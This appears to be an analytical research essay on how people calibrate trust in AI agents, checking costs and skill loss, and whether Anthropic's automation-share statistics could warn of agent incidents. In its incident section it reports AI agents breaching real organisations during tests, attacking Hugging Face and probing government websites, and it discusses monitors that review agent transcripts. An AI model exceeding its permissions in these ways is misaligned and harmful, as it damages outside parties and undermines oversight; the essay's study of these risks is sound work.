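Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley's *Humans and Automation* (1997) describes two opposite mistakes. Misuse is overreliance, as when an operator stops watching a machine that still needs watching. (AI companies usually use the word for something else, such as fraud or hacking.) Disuse is neglect of a machine that would have helped, as when staff switch off an alarm after too many false alarms. The paper also describes abuse, in which designers or managers automate a job without regard for how the people left in it will perform. An employer who gives one person forty agents to supervise could be committing abuse in this sense, however careful that person is.

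John Lee and Katrina See's *Trust in Automation* (2004) explains misuse and disuse of automation through trust. It defines trust as the attitude that a system will help someone reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they stand to lose something. Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do. Too much trust leads to misuse and too little leads to disuse. One of the paper's examples is the cruise ship Royal Majesty, which ran aground off Nantucket in 1995. Its navigation system had lost the satellite signal, and the crew followed the wrong position for more than a day although other instruments could have corrected it.

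Someone can trust a system the right amount on average and still trust it with the wrong tasks. Lee and See use the term "resolution" for how closely a person's trust follows differences in what the system can do. Suppose two people each delegate 40 of their 100 tasks to a model that would get 20 of the 100 wrong. One picks tasks at random, so about 8 come back wrong. The other has noticed that the model is reliable at formatting and summaries and delegates only tasks with a 5% error rate, so about 2 come back wrong, even though both people have the same automation share.

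### The same rise with opposite effects

A rise in delegation can go with fewer uncaught errors or more of them. In this example, people begin by delegating 30 of every 100 tasks to a model that gets 20% of them wrong:

| Case | Tasks delegated per 100 | Error rate | Tasks checked | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 30 | 20% | None | 6 |
| Better model | 40 | 10% | None | 4 |
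| More confidence in the same model | 40 | 20% | None | 8 |
| More confidence and more checking | 40 | 20% | Half | 4 |

The last row assumes that a check finds every error. Delegation rises by 10 points in all three cases, so an analyst who saw only the share couldn't tell them apart.

If nobody checks delegated work, uncaught errors stay level only if the error rate falls in inverse proportion to the rise in delegation. If delegation rises by a third, for example, a 20% error rate has to fall to 15%. On Claude.ai the directive share rose from 27% in December 2024 to 39% in August 2025, so the failure rate in directive conversations would have had to fall by about 31%. The Anthropic Economic Index has no success rates for those dates. Anthropic first measured success systematically in the January 2026 edition, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time*.

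Checking takes time, so checking everything isn't the right standard either. A check is worth making when

error rate × chance that the check finds the error × cost of the error > cost of the check.

Suppose a missed mistake takes an hour to repair, and a seven-minute check finds 80% of mistakes. If an old model makes mistakes on 20% of tasks and a new model on 10%, checking saves an average of 9.6 minutes of repairs per task with the old model but only 4.8 with the new one. A sensible user would therefore check the old model's work and stop checking the new model's. Over 100 delegated tasks, undetected errors would rise from 4 to 10, but the total time spent on checks and repairs would fall from 940 minutes to 600.

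So warranted trust can let more errors through than careful checking did. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm an error does and who bears it. If a mistake would destroy a week of work, the same seven-minute check saves more than three hours on average, even with the better model. A user who sends a customer an unchecked letter saves seven minutes, but the customer may lose an hour to a mistake in it.

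### Better models or more practice

Appel and colleagues asked whether the 2025 rise in directive use came from better models or from users' growing confidence, which they call a form of learning by doing. The answer affects wages. If models can do more tasks alone, workers who do those tasks face a greater risk of displacement, but if the rise came from practice, the workers who adapt best should earn more.

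For agentic risk, learning by doing combines two things that ought to be kept apart. Practice can teach people which tasks a model does well, and it can also just make them comfortable. Only the first improves calibration. The explanations make different predictions:

| | Better models | Learning by doing |
|---|---|---|
| New and experienced users on the same date | Delegate about equally on the same tasks | Experienced users delegate more |
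| When a better model arrives | Delegation rises for everyone, on the tasks it does better | No sudden change |
| Failures in delegated work | Fall for everyone | Fall with experience if people gain skill, but not if they gain only confidence |

The Decoder reports that, in the February 2026 data, longer-standing users were 8.7 percentage points less likely than newcomers to use Claude directively and more likely to iterate on their work. This contradicts the prediction that experienced users delegate more.

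They also succeeded more often, by Claude's own judgement. The gap was about 5 points overall and 3 within the same narrow task. It was about 4 when Anthropic also controlled for the Claude model, the country, and whether the conversation was for work, coursework or personal use. Better models can't explain the gap, because that last comparison is between people using the same model.

Fewer one-shot (directive) requests probably explain only part of the roughly 4-point gap in success. If directive conversations succeed 18 points less often than the rest, an 8.7-point difference in directive use would produce a success gap of about 1.6 points. The 18-point figure is the gap Anthropic found between the API and Claude.ai in November 2025. The other 2.4 points would have to come from something else, such as clearer instructions.

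Experienced users may succeed more often because they have had more practice. The schooling needed to understand a user's prompts rose by almost a year for each additional year on Claude, so experienced users were succeeding more often while asking for harder things. The success rate may also rise because less successful users leave. For example, if 100 people sign up together, half succeeding in 70% of their conversations and half in 60%, and 40 of the less successful half leave, the average among those who remain rises from 65% to about 68% without anyone improving. Anthropic acknowledges this survivorship bias and the possibility that early adopters were already more technical. Its controls rule out simple versions of these explanations, such as experienced users bringing different tasks, but not a difference in ability.

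The comparison can't test whether better models explain rising delegation, because both groups had access to the same models in the same week. Changes over time could test this, but that evidence is poor. Directive use fell between August and November 2025, although Anthropic had released newer models. Either better models don't raise delegation by themselves, or the switch to a different labelling model caused the fall.

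If practice teaches chat users anything, it seems to teach them when to stay involved. A falling directive share could then mean that trust is becoming better calibrated, and newcomers would be the main concern. If directive conversations failed 35% of the time for newcomers and 31% for longer-standing users, directive shares of 38.1% and 29.4% would mean about 13 and 9 failed delegations per 100 conversations, respectively.

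Coding agents complicate this, because experienced Claude Code users approve actions automatically more often than new users. Both results can reflect good judgement. In its June 2026 study of Claude Code, Anthropic found that people with more expertise in the subject got more work out of Claude per instruction. An expert can specify the job well and recognise a bad result, so a long unattended run may be a reasonable risk for them but a poor one for a beginner.

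### What heavy delegators say about themselves

The June 2026 edition of the Index linked about 9,700 survey responses to the respondents' sessions. Respondents with a larger share of automated sessions tended to be more optimistic about what AI would do for them over the next year. This held for all six aspects of work in the survey: pay, job security, the ability to find a new job, meaning, autonomy and human interaction. The links were strongest for pay and finding a job. The results barely changed when Anthropic controlled for how long people had used Claude, its stand-in for enthusiasm, which might lead people both to delegate more and to expect more.

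68% of respondents said they were learning more with AI, and 57% said AI had made their skills more valuable. Heavier delegators were more likely than lighter ones to say their skills had gained value, and about as likely to say they were learning. In Anthropic's view, these results don't support the common worry that delegation means offloading thinking, though it adds that people can lose skills without noticing, even while they report learning more.

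That caveat is important, and the survey has others. Anthropic invited a random sample of users, but responding was voluntary, and the company excluded anyone with fewer than five sessions. People who had relied on Claude, been harmed by doing so and stopped using it couldn't take part. Computing workers made up roughly 30% of respondents, compared with 4% of US employment. Programming mistakes often become obvious when the program fails to run, so programmers may get more corrective feedback on delegated work than lawyers or marketers do.

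The flat line for learning may also hide a modest slope. Anthropic estimated each person's automation share from at most 20 sessions, and the noise in 20 sessions accounts for about a quarter of the spread between individuals. Because automation share is on the horizontal axis, this noise flattens the fitted line, so a true decline in learning as automation rises would look at least a quarter smaller than it was. The distortion is worse for respondents with only five or six sessions.

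Respondents with at least 15 years of work experience put the share of their tasks that AI could do about 10 points lower than people in their first year did. Many said that AI lacks judgement and an understanding of context. Experienced workers may see errors that beginners miss, in which case the beginners trust AI too much. They may also be underrating a tool that could help them, which would be disuse. Finding out which is true would require comparing the estimates with Claude's actual error rate on their tasks.

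Experiments that compared people's opinions with measured outcomes give reason to doubt the opinions. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), Hamsa Bastani and colleagues randomly gave some of nearly a thousand Turkish secondary-school students a GPT-4 chatbot while they practised mathematics. Students with a plain chatbot scored 48% higher in practice than students without one. When they then took an exam without the chatbot, they scored 17% lower than students who had never had it, yet they didn't think they had learned less. A version that gave teacher-designed hints instead of answers largely removed the harm.

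Adults misjudge their own results too. In a 2025 trial by METR, 16 experienced open-source programmers worked on 246 tasks, each randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. They took 19% longer with AI, but afterwards estimated that it had made them 20% faster. The tools date from early 2025, so the slowdown is a poor guide to current agents. The 39-point error in the programmers' estimates is still relevant to the survey, where 86% of respondents reported that AI had made them faster.

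### Experiments on checking

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave tested whether people notice wrong answers from AI. In three experiments, 1,372 participants solved reasoning puzzles in which the obvious answer is wrong. They could consult an AI assistant that had hidden instructions to give either a right or a wrong answer. In the first experiment, accuracy was 25 points higher than without AI when the assistant was right, and 15 points lower when it was wrong. Participants who used the assistant were also more confident, including after errors. Paying participants for correct answers and giving them feedback on each answer improved performance but did not remove the effect.

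These results imply that following the assistant uncritically raises average accuracy whenever it is right more than 37.5% of the time. If it were right 90% of the time, people would gain about 21 points on average. They would still be overrelying on it, because they would accept some wrong answers to questions they would have got right alone. A company that measured only average performance would record a success and miss the overreliance.

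Training may not be enough to prevent overreliance. Ihsan Qazi, Ayesha Ali and colleagues ran a randomised trial in 2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course on using AI. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases with advice from ChatGPT available. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three cases. Those doctors scored 73% for diagnostic reasoning, against 85% for the others, a gap of 14 percentage points after adjustment. Real systems are rarely wrong half of the time, so the trial shows that trained professionals can be misled, but not how often this happens in clinical practice.

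Rarer errors may be harder to catch. In a 1993 experiment, Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh had people fly a simulated aircraft while an automated system monitored the engine gauges. People detected about 82% of the system's failures when its reliability varied over the session, but only about a third when its reliability stayed constant. Supervising an AI agent that succeeds steadily for weeks is close to the constant-reliability condition.

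Ordinary use looks less alarming. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* summarises a study by Stanford's Social and Language Technologies Lab of how people collaborate with Claude. The lab had access to aggregated data from roughly 250,000 conversations through a pilot for outside groups. In over half of conversations, people delegated consequential tasks (work that affects others or is hard to undo). In nearly three-quarters, though, the person set the direction while Claude assisted, and people usually adapted Claude's output instead of using it verbatim.

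A user can adapt a text without checking it, for example by softening the tone of a legal letter and leaving the wrong deadline in place. The categories depend on Claude's judgement of each conversation, and Anthropic warns that a badly worded question can sort conversations into misleading groups, an error nobody can correct by reading the conversations. The Stanford researchers could only test their questions beforehand on WildChat, a public collection that contains more casual and creative use.

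Anthropic's *AI Fluency Index* (2026) also looks for checking inside chats, using 9,830 Claude.ai conversations from January 2026. When Claude produced something finished, such as a document or an app, users gave more precise instructions, but they were 3.7 percentage points less likely to check facts and 3.1 points less likely to question Claude's reasoning. Users may have tested the results outside the chat. If they didn't, they checked less when the output looked finished, which is also when they were most likely to use it.

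### Keeping the skill to check

A loss of skill lowers the user's chance of finding an error when they check. If that chance fell from 80% to 40%, the same number of checks would find half as many errors. Under the rule for when to check, each check would also be less worthwhile, so a rational user would make fewer of them.

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin tested how AI help affects learning new skills. They asked 52 mostly junior software engineers to complete programming tasks with Trio, a Python library new to them. A randomly chosen half could use an AI assistant. Everyone then took a quiz without AI, and the assisted group averaged 50%, compared with 67% for the group that had coded by hand. The gap was largest on debugging questions, which test the skill people need to catch mistakes in generated code. The assisted group finished about two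 minutes sooner, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Scores within the assisted group varied with how people used the assistant. Those who had it write all the code, or kept asking it to fix errors, averaged below 40%. Those who asked it conceptual questions and wrote the code themselves averaged at least 65%. The low scorers' habits correspond closely to Anthropic's "directive" and "feedback loop" labels, and the high scorers' habits to its "learning" label. This is the best evidence that the distinction between automation and augmentation matters for oversight, but it is limited. Each pattern included only a few people, and people chose their own pattern, so weaker programmers may have delegated more because they were struggling.

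Survey respondents who delegated heavily reported learning as much as anyone else, which doesn't necessarily contradict the trial. They were describing their work overall, while the trial measured what people learned about one unfamiliar library within about an hour of first using it. Someone can learn a lot about managing a project with Claude while learning little about the project's code.

Established skills may fade too. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025, *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*) compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres before and after the centres introduced AI that highlights possible growths. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after. The drop came after only months of exposure among 19 highly experienced doctors, though the study was observational,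 so a change in patients or workload could explain some of it.

### Anthropic's own staff

Anthropic's employees are probably the most intensive users of AI agents whose habits anyone has described in detail, and in 2025 their delegation looked well calibrated. According to Entrepreneur's *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI*, the company surveyed 132 engineers, interviewed 53 and studied their Claude Code use. Anthropic reported in December that employees said they used Claude in 60% of their work, but most said they could "fully delegate" only 0–20% of it. The engineers preferred to delegate tasks whose results they could easily check, which is good resolution in Lee and See's sense. Some already worried about losing their deeper coding skills.

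By August 2026, the amount of work to check had changed. Wilmers and colleagues estimated that reading all agent output would take half the working week, or about 20 hours, even for non-technical staff. They drew on internal data and, according to NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why*, 17 interviews. Inc. Russia gives the same proportion, but Infobae's *Anthropic redujo a la mitad la contratación de empleados jóvenes* (2026) reports a much smaller figure of more than half a working day per week, or a little over 4 hours. People could read everything and still do their jobs if it took 4 hours a week but not if it took 20, and even the lower figure would not show whether they do.

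Code commits (saved changes to a program) per engineer rose to about five times their level of six months earlier. An engineer who used to spend 30 minutes reviewing each commit, and has no more time for reviews than before, would now have 6 minutes for each, even if their trust in Claude hasn't changed. Calibrated trust would then require either much more reliable code or other checks, such as automated tests and the monitors that Anthropic runs on its internal agents.

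According to Infobae, Anthropic says it has seen no sign of falling code quality but acknowledges that more code isn't necessarily better code. This is modest evidence that the trust is warranted. A serious decline would probably show up in outages and repairs, but flaws that surface only under unusual conditions could take longer than six months to appear. Employees also spend 20% more time in meetings than a year earlier, which the company links to a need to validate decisions that one person used to make. Some scrutiny may have moved from individual outputs to plans, although workforce growth accounts for part of the increase.

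Junior technical employees would traditionally have learned to review code by writing it, but at Anthropic they now spend their days with agents that do the routine work. They also fell from 21% to 14% of technical staff after early 2025, and from 27% to 9% of technical hires. When Anthropic surveyed its managers in April 2026, roughly one in three in machine learning and one in five in software engineering reported that AI had led them to cut back on hiring. However, Anthropic tripled in size in a year, and technical staff fell only from 61% to 56% of the total. These figures imply that the number of junior technical employees still rose by roughly 80%.

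A Drexel University professor quoted by Inc. Russia describes how this can go wrong. An AI system works reliably for months, so the employee learns that checking rarely changes the result. When the system fails, the company expects that employee to step in and take responsibility. By the checking rule, skipping the check may have been reasonable for every ordinary task and still be disastrous for the one where an error causes a large loss.

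Anthropic could test whether its staff overrely on agents by planting errors in the agents' work, much as airport security software inserts images of weapons into X-ray scans to test screeners. If reviewers caught 150 of 200 planted errors, their detection rate would be 75%, give or take 6 points. Suppose that a year later the detection rate had fallen to 60%, while the agents' own error rate had fallen from 20% to 10%. The share of tasks with uncaught errors would have fallen slightly, from 5% to 4%, even though reviewers had become less careful. If the agents' error rate had stayed at 20%, that share would have risen to 8%.

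## Whether the share moves before harm does

The automation share can warn of accidents caused by excessive trust in agents only if it rises before they happen, and early enough for someone to act. Economists face the same problem with recessions, and since the 1930s they have looked for statistics that turn down before the rest of the economy does. They have developed strict tests for these leading indicators, but there are too few published automation figures to apply most of them.

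### How economists test a leading indicator

In 1938, Wesley Mitchell and Arthur Burns described an ideal indicator of recessions and recoveries. It would cover at least half a century, turn a fixed number of months before each recession or recovery, and never change direction at any other time. No real series comes close to this. Moore and Shiskin (1967), in *An Explicit Scoring System for Business Cycle Indicators*, therefore scored American economic series from 0 to 100 on six criteria. Zarnowitz (1992), in *Composite Indexes of Leading, Coincident, and Lagging Indicators*, restates the criteria as questions, which apply to the automation share with little change:

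| Criterion | Question | Weight in 1967 | The automation share on Claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic significance | Does the measure play an understood part in the process? | 20% | Plausible for customer use, if people who delegate more check less |
| Statistical adequacy | Does it measure the process well, and in the same way over time? | 20% | Anthropic changed the labelling model and the mix of products |
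| Conformity | Does it move with the outcome, and only then? | 20% | Nobody keeps an agreed record of agent incidents to compare it with |
| Timing | Does it lead by a consistent interval? | 20% | One clear rise so far |
| Smoothness | Can an analyst soon tell a real turn from noise? | 10% | A change of labelling model can move it by 4 points |
| Currency | Does it come out promptly and often? | 10% | The November 2025 figure came out eight weeks after the sample |

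The conformity criterion covers both false alarms, when the series turns but no recession follows, and misses, when a recession comes without a turn. The economic significance criterion requires a mechanism. Moore and Shiskin call this criterion "the sine qua non" and would give little weight to a series with no role in the business cycle, however good its record.

Manufacturers' new orders for durable goods should lead the business cycle because firms order machinery before anyone builds it. Between 1920 and 1965, orders rose in all nine expansions and fell in all nine contractions, after allowing for their usual lead. The median lead was 8 months at peaks and 2 months at troughs, but the lead at peaks varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 10 months. Orders also turned down in January 1951 without a recession. Moore and Shiskin gave the series 78 points, against an average of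 62.

A forecaster also has to decide how large a movement counts as a warning. Kaminsky, Lizondo and Reinhart, in *Leading indicators of currency crises*, monitor several indicators that tend to behave unusually before a currency collapses. They treat an indicator crossing its threshold as a signal that a crisis may follow within 24 months. They chose the thresholds to balance the risk of many false signals against the risk of many missed crises.

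For example, suppose 12 of 60 months of data come shortly before a crisis. With a low threshold, an indicator might signal in 6 of those 12 months and in 12 of the 48 quiet ones, so only a third of its 18 signals would be right. With a higher threshold, it might signal in 3 months of each group. Half of its signals would then be right, but it would miss 9 of the 12 pre-crisis months.

*Do Indicators of Financial Crises Work?* (Edison, 2000) tested an extended version of this system at the US Federal Reserve. The model showed signs of vulnerability in the Asian economies months before their crisis began in July 1997, but it frequently missed crises or predicted ones that did not occur. Edison recommends it as a diagnostic tool alongside ordinary surveillance of each country. This mixed record came from a method that its inventors had fitted to monthly data on 20 countries over 25 years, whereas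 the published automation shares cover one company's chat product over 14 months.

### Five readings and one rise

The five published automation shares for Claude.ai are about 43%, 43%, 49%, 45% and 44%, so the share rose clearly in only one of the four intervals between them.

With only four intervals, even a perfect match between rises in the share and serious incidents would prove little. If a serious incident followed one of them and the single rise fell at random, the two would line up a quarter of the time. Economists usually want a result that chance would produce less than one time in 20. With one rise and one incident, that would take more than 20 intervals, or over five years of quarterly readings. With two rises, each followed by an incident, and no other incidents, seven intervals would be enough, because there are 21 ways to choose two intervals from seven.

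Short records can also exaggerate how much notice an indicator gives. Moore and Shiskin describe an unemployment series for married men that led business peaks by an average of 15 months, but that average came from only two peaks, with leads of 19 and 11 months. Longer unemployment series suggested that the typical lead was closer to 4 months, so a policymaker who planned around 15 months would probably have started almost a year late.

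The automation share also does badly on Moore and Shiskin's suggested test for preliminary statistics, that revisions should be smaller on average than movements in the underlying trend. The share moved by 4 points when Appel and colleagues relabelled the August 2025 sample, while the average change between editions, ignoring direction, was about 2.75 points. One revision is weak evidence for this comparison, but Anthropic has published no others.

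With the daily sampling introduced in the June 2026 edition, Anthropic could spot a real rise in the share within a few weeks and check whether it coincided with a product launch. Moore and Shiskin prefer frequent data even when they are erratic, since an analyst can average them over longer periods. But the timing test depends on the number of serious incidents, which daily sampling does not increase.

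### Agent incidents since 2025

Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a group it judged to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code to try to spy on roughly 30 organisations, and had succeeded in a small number of cases. Anthropic had detected the campaign in mid-September. It estimated that the AI did 80–90% of the work, while people stepped in at a handful of decision points.

The best-known incidents of 2026 happened inside AI companies. In July, during a test of their hacking ability, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's investigation, published in August, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI paused some of its training after the attack was discovered. Anadolu Agency reported on 31 July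 that Anthropic's models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, the earliest in April. In September, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites over the summer.

| Incident | Where it arose | Latest earlier Claude.ai sample | Change from the sample before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign, detected September 2025 | Customer use of Claude Code | 49%, August 2025 | +6 points, or +2 with the older labelling model |
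| Breaches of three organisations, from April 2026 | Anthropic's own tests | 44%, February 2026 | −1 point |
| Attack on Hugging Face, July 2026 | OpenAI's own tests | 44%, February 2026 | −1 point |
| Probing of government websites, summer 2026 | OpenAI's own agents | 44%, February 2026 | −1 point |

The automation share rose before the espionage campaign, but the rise gave outsiders no useful warning because Anthropic published the August figure in September, the month in which it detected the campaign. There is also no plausible mechanism by which office workers delegating more of their emails would lead a state-backed group to spy. The group worked through Claude Code, which was outside the Claude.ai sample, and Anthropic's August sample excluded conversations it had flagged as possible violations.

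The incidents of 2026 followed a slight fall in the chat share. The API share, which covers more software that runs without a person, had also fallen in February. An indicator that normally catches 70% of incidents should miss three in a row only about 3% of the time, so three misses would ordinarily be strong evidence against it. These misses are weaker evidence because the three incidents came from two companies within a few months and are hardly independent. The latest overall reading was also two months old when Anthropic's breaches began and five months old when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, so the share could have risen in the spring.

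More importantly, consumer samples do not include a company's own training and testing. Ordinary users could have delegated much more or much less in early 2026 without changing how OpenAI ran its cyber tests. The best argument for a connection is that more capable models might both lead customers to delegate more and make agents more dangerous in tests, so a rise in delegation could be an early sign of the danger. But a company can get that warning by measuring its models' capabilities directly before it runs the tests.

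The result of any comparison also depends on the length of the warning period. With the 24-month window that Kaminsky and colleagues use, the August 2025 rise would count as a correct signal for every incident in the table, because the window runs until August 2027. With a three-month window, it would count only for the espionage campaign. The 24-month window is longer than the period the published chat shares cover, so almost any early rise would look like a correct signal.

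Dating the incidents is just as difficult. Anthropic's breaches began in April and became public at the end of July, so any indicator's apparent lead changes by more than three months depending on which date the analyst uses. Economists avoid this problem by agreeing on dates for recessions. Edison counts a currency crisis whenever an index of pressure on the currency exceeds its average by more than 2.5 standard deviations, and notes that there are fewer crises under the cutoff of 3 that other researchers had used. AI incidents have no comparable definition, and the public learns about many of them only when a company chooses to disclose them.

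### Share against volume

Even a share that moved reliably before harm could fall while delegation rose, if total use grew. If 49% of 1 million sessions are automated, people have delegated 490,000 tasks. If use then grows to 4 million sessions and the share falls to 45%, they have delegated 1.8 million, or about 3.7 times as many.

The earlier formula for uncaught mistakes had a single term for unattended consequential action. With that term split in two, the expected number of mistakes, or exposure, is

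exposure = sessions × share delegated × share unattended × share consequential × failure rate

Each fraction applies only to the sessions left by the one before it. The following figures are invented:

| | Before | After | Multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 1,000,000 | 4,000,000 | 4 |
| Share delegated | 49% | 45% | 0.92 |
| Share unattended | 20% | 30% | 1.5 |
| Share consequential | 2% | 3% | 1.5 |
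| Failure rate | 5% | 4% | 0.8 |
| Exposure | 98 | 648 | 6.6 |

Failures rise more than sixfold although the system has become more reliable and the automation share has fallen. The share delegated can rise from 45% to at most 100%, which multiplies exposure by 2.2 if the other terms stay the same, whereas the number of sessions can grow tenfold. The share unattended can also grow by a large factor if it starts low, and a company can change it for many people at once by changing a default setting.

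The formula covers accidents, so it doesn't describe the espionage campaign, where Claude was doing what its user wanted. For that case, the last term would have to be the fraction of sessions with a malicious purpose. For the incidents in testing, the relevant sessions are the company's own test runs.

Anthropic's system for reviewing its agents' work afterwards flags one or two transcripts in every 1,000, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. Given the weekly total of flagged transcripts that Mint reports, the agents must produce between 50 and 100 million transcripts a week. About 50 of those reach a person, or one in every 1 to 2 million. If the agents' activity doubled and the monitors missed the same fraction of harmful actions, about twice as many would get through.

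### A better series

A series meant to warn of agentic risk would need to report session counts as well as shares. AI companies treat their traffic as a commercial secret, but they could publish an index with the first month set at 100. If the index rose from 100 to 400 while the automation share fell from 49% to 45%, readers could work out that the number of delegated sessions had grown 3.7-fold without learning how many customers the company has.

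Anthropic would also have to keep the classifier fixed, or link each new one to the last, and pool data across its products. The June 2026 edition partly does this by reporting monthly results for chat and Cowork combined, and for the API separately. Anthropic expects that accurately classifying Claude's work "will remain a moving target", partly because AI systems may increasingly exchange messages with each other in ways that simple classifiers can't interpret. For those exchanges, a record of what the agents changed may be easier to keep consistent than a label for how they collaborated.

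Weights for consequence would make the series respond to the kind of work people delegate. Suppose that a session with no outside effect counts 0, a change that is easy to undo counts 1, a change that affects other people counts 10, and an irreversible payment or deletion counts 100:

| Sessions in a month | Weight | January | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| No outside effect | 0 | 900,000 | 900,000 |
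| Easy to undo | 1 | 90,000 | 85,000 |
| Affects other people | 10 | 9,000 | 12,000 |
| Irreversible | 100 | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Weighted total | | 280,000 | 505,000 |

The weighted total rises by 80%, although the number of sessions and the number with any outside effect are the same in both months. The size of the rise depends heavily on the weights, and it would be only 24% if an irreversible action counted 10 instead of 100. Moore and Shiskin had the same difficulty with their scores, and concluded that an explicit system may only move some of the judgement to an earlier stage. They still thought it worthwhile, because researchers have to state their judgements and others can revise them. A company could publish the counts for each class of action so that readers can apply their own weights.

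The most promising measures cover early steps in the process that leads to harm. An agent can't pay the wrong supplier until someone has connected it to a payment account. A count of new permissions to send money, publish text, delete records or message customers would therefore come before the accidents that depend on them. The lead might be anything from a day to several years, and most permissions would never lead to harm, so the measure would be useful only if its false alarms were tolerable. But it has a mechanism linking it to later harm, which the automation share lacks. Stein's data on the growth of action tools are close to this measure, but they don't include whether anyone gave the tools access to real accounts.

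Zarnowitz recommends combining several indicators because different causes dominate at different times and independent errors partly cancel out. A composite for agents might use new permissions, the share of sessions that run without approval, and the number of actions that monitors block. The composite would lose much of the benefit if the same Claude model produced every component, since a bias in that model would skew them all in the same direction. It would be safer to combine one or two measures that need a model's judgement with counts that ordinary code can produce.

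Researchers could also gain statistical power by following many groups instead of one total, as Edison did with countries. A company might follow 2,000 business customers for a year, half of which had recently increased their unattended use. If 30 incidents occurred in that half and 15 in the other, chance alone would produce a gap at least that wide about 4% of the time. Customers that increase their unattended use may also be larger or more likely to report problems, and researchers would have to adjust for that. Even so, they would learn more about timing from one year of such data than from decades of a single series with one rise.

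The share can give early warning only if companies keep publishing it. *When AI Builds AI*, a January 2026 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), found that public evidence about the automation of AI research depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases" by companies. The same is true of delegation data. In June 2026, just before the most serious incidents became public, Anthropic stopped giving an overall automation share in the main text of its Economic Index. It did so because its method had changed, but an indicator is a weak basis for policy if its publisher can drop it at any time.

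### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

On 17 September 2026 Anthropic published its R&D Automation Index, which grades the company's AI research and development on Epoch AI's scale. Anthropic estimates that the share at AL4, where AI "leads" and a person supervises, rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. At AL3, the level below, AI works under close human direction. Mint reports that Anthropic built the measure from internal work records, including Slack messages.

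Grading makes the index more informative than a simple split between automation and augmentation. In August, more than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above and Claude led 26%, so at least 64% was at AL3. If Anthropic had reported only whether AI played a substantial part, the figure would have been over 90%, with almost no room to rise. Ghaffary describes the 90% as work on which Claude collaborates with staff, but it must include the 26%, since the two would otherwise total more than 100%.

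Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its software in May 2026. The 26% figure, from three months later, is much lower, and it measures who led the work rather than who wrote the code. An engineer who plans a change, has Claude write it and then revises it line by line adds to the 80% figure but not to the 26%.

Unlike the consumer samples, the index covers research inside a company, where the incidents of 2026 happened. Agents there have access to the company's systems, and their number grows each month. But the index measures how much of the work AI leads, not whether agents stay within their permissions. Anthropic also published it after all the incidents in the table and has released only two readings, which fit almost any forecast. If the share keeps gaining 25 points every six months, AI will lead half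 of the work by February 2027. If the share instead kept doubling as fast as it did between 1% and 26%, it would have passed 50% about six weeks after the August reading.

The main weakness of the index is that Claude rates work done by Claude. According to Business Today, Anthropic acknowledges both the lack of a standard method and the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work. The rater may accept an agent's own account of a finished task as accurate, and may give too little weight to guidance that a colleague gave in conversation and never wrote down. Both errors would make the AL4 share too high. If the rater rated one in five AL3 tasks as AL4 and made no other mistakes, the true AL4 share in August would be about 10%, not 26%.

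Such an error could not easily have produced the rise, though. If 60% of the work had been at AL3 in February, the same rater would have put 12% of the work at AL4, but Anthropic reported less than 1%. The rater's errors could have created the rise only if they grew between the two dates, perhaps because Anthropic used a newer model or because agents had begun to write more of the records. The rise of about 25 points is also six times the gap that changing the labelling model caused in the Claude.ai share. The evidence that the index rose is therefore much stronger than the evidence for its level.

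Surveying employees instead would not necessarily give a better answer. METR (2026) reviewed the AI research section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, which relied partly on a staff survey about how people used the model. METR concluded that the survey provided little evidence about overall risk because of its sample size, coarse questions, framing and the difficulty of getting calibrated answers. It also objected that the report overlooked how much AI could speed up research before fully automating it. This supports using a graded scale, because a company that watched only for AL5, where no person is in the loop, could miss the acceleration at AL3 and AL4.

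Outside evaluators could test the ratings. Ghaffary reports that Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several organisations, with access to internal data comparable to its employees'. They could draw 400 work items at random and grade them without seeing Claude's ratings, which would give a margin of error of about 4 points on an AL4 share of 26%. Interviews with the people who supervised each task would supply details missing from the written records. If the evaluators graded records from February the same way, they could also check whether Claude's ratings had become more generous as the share rose.
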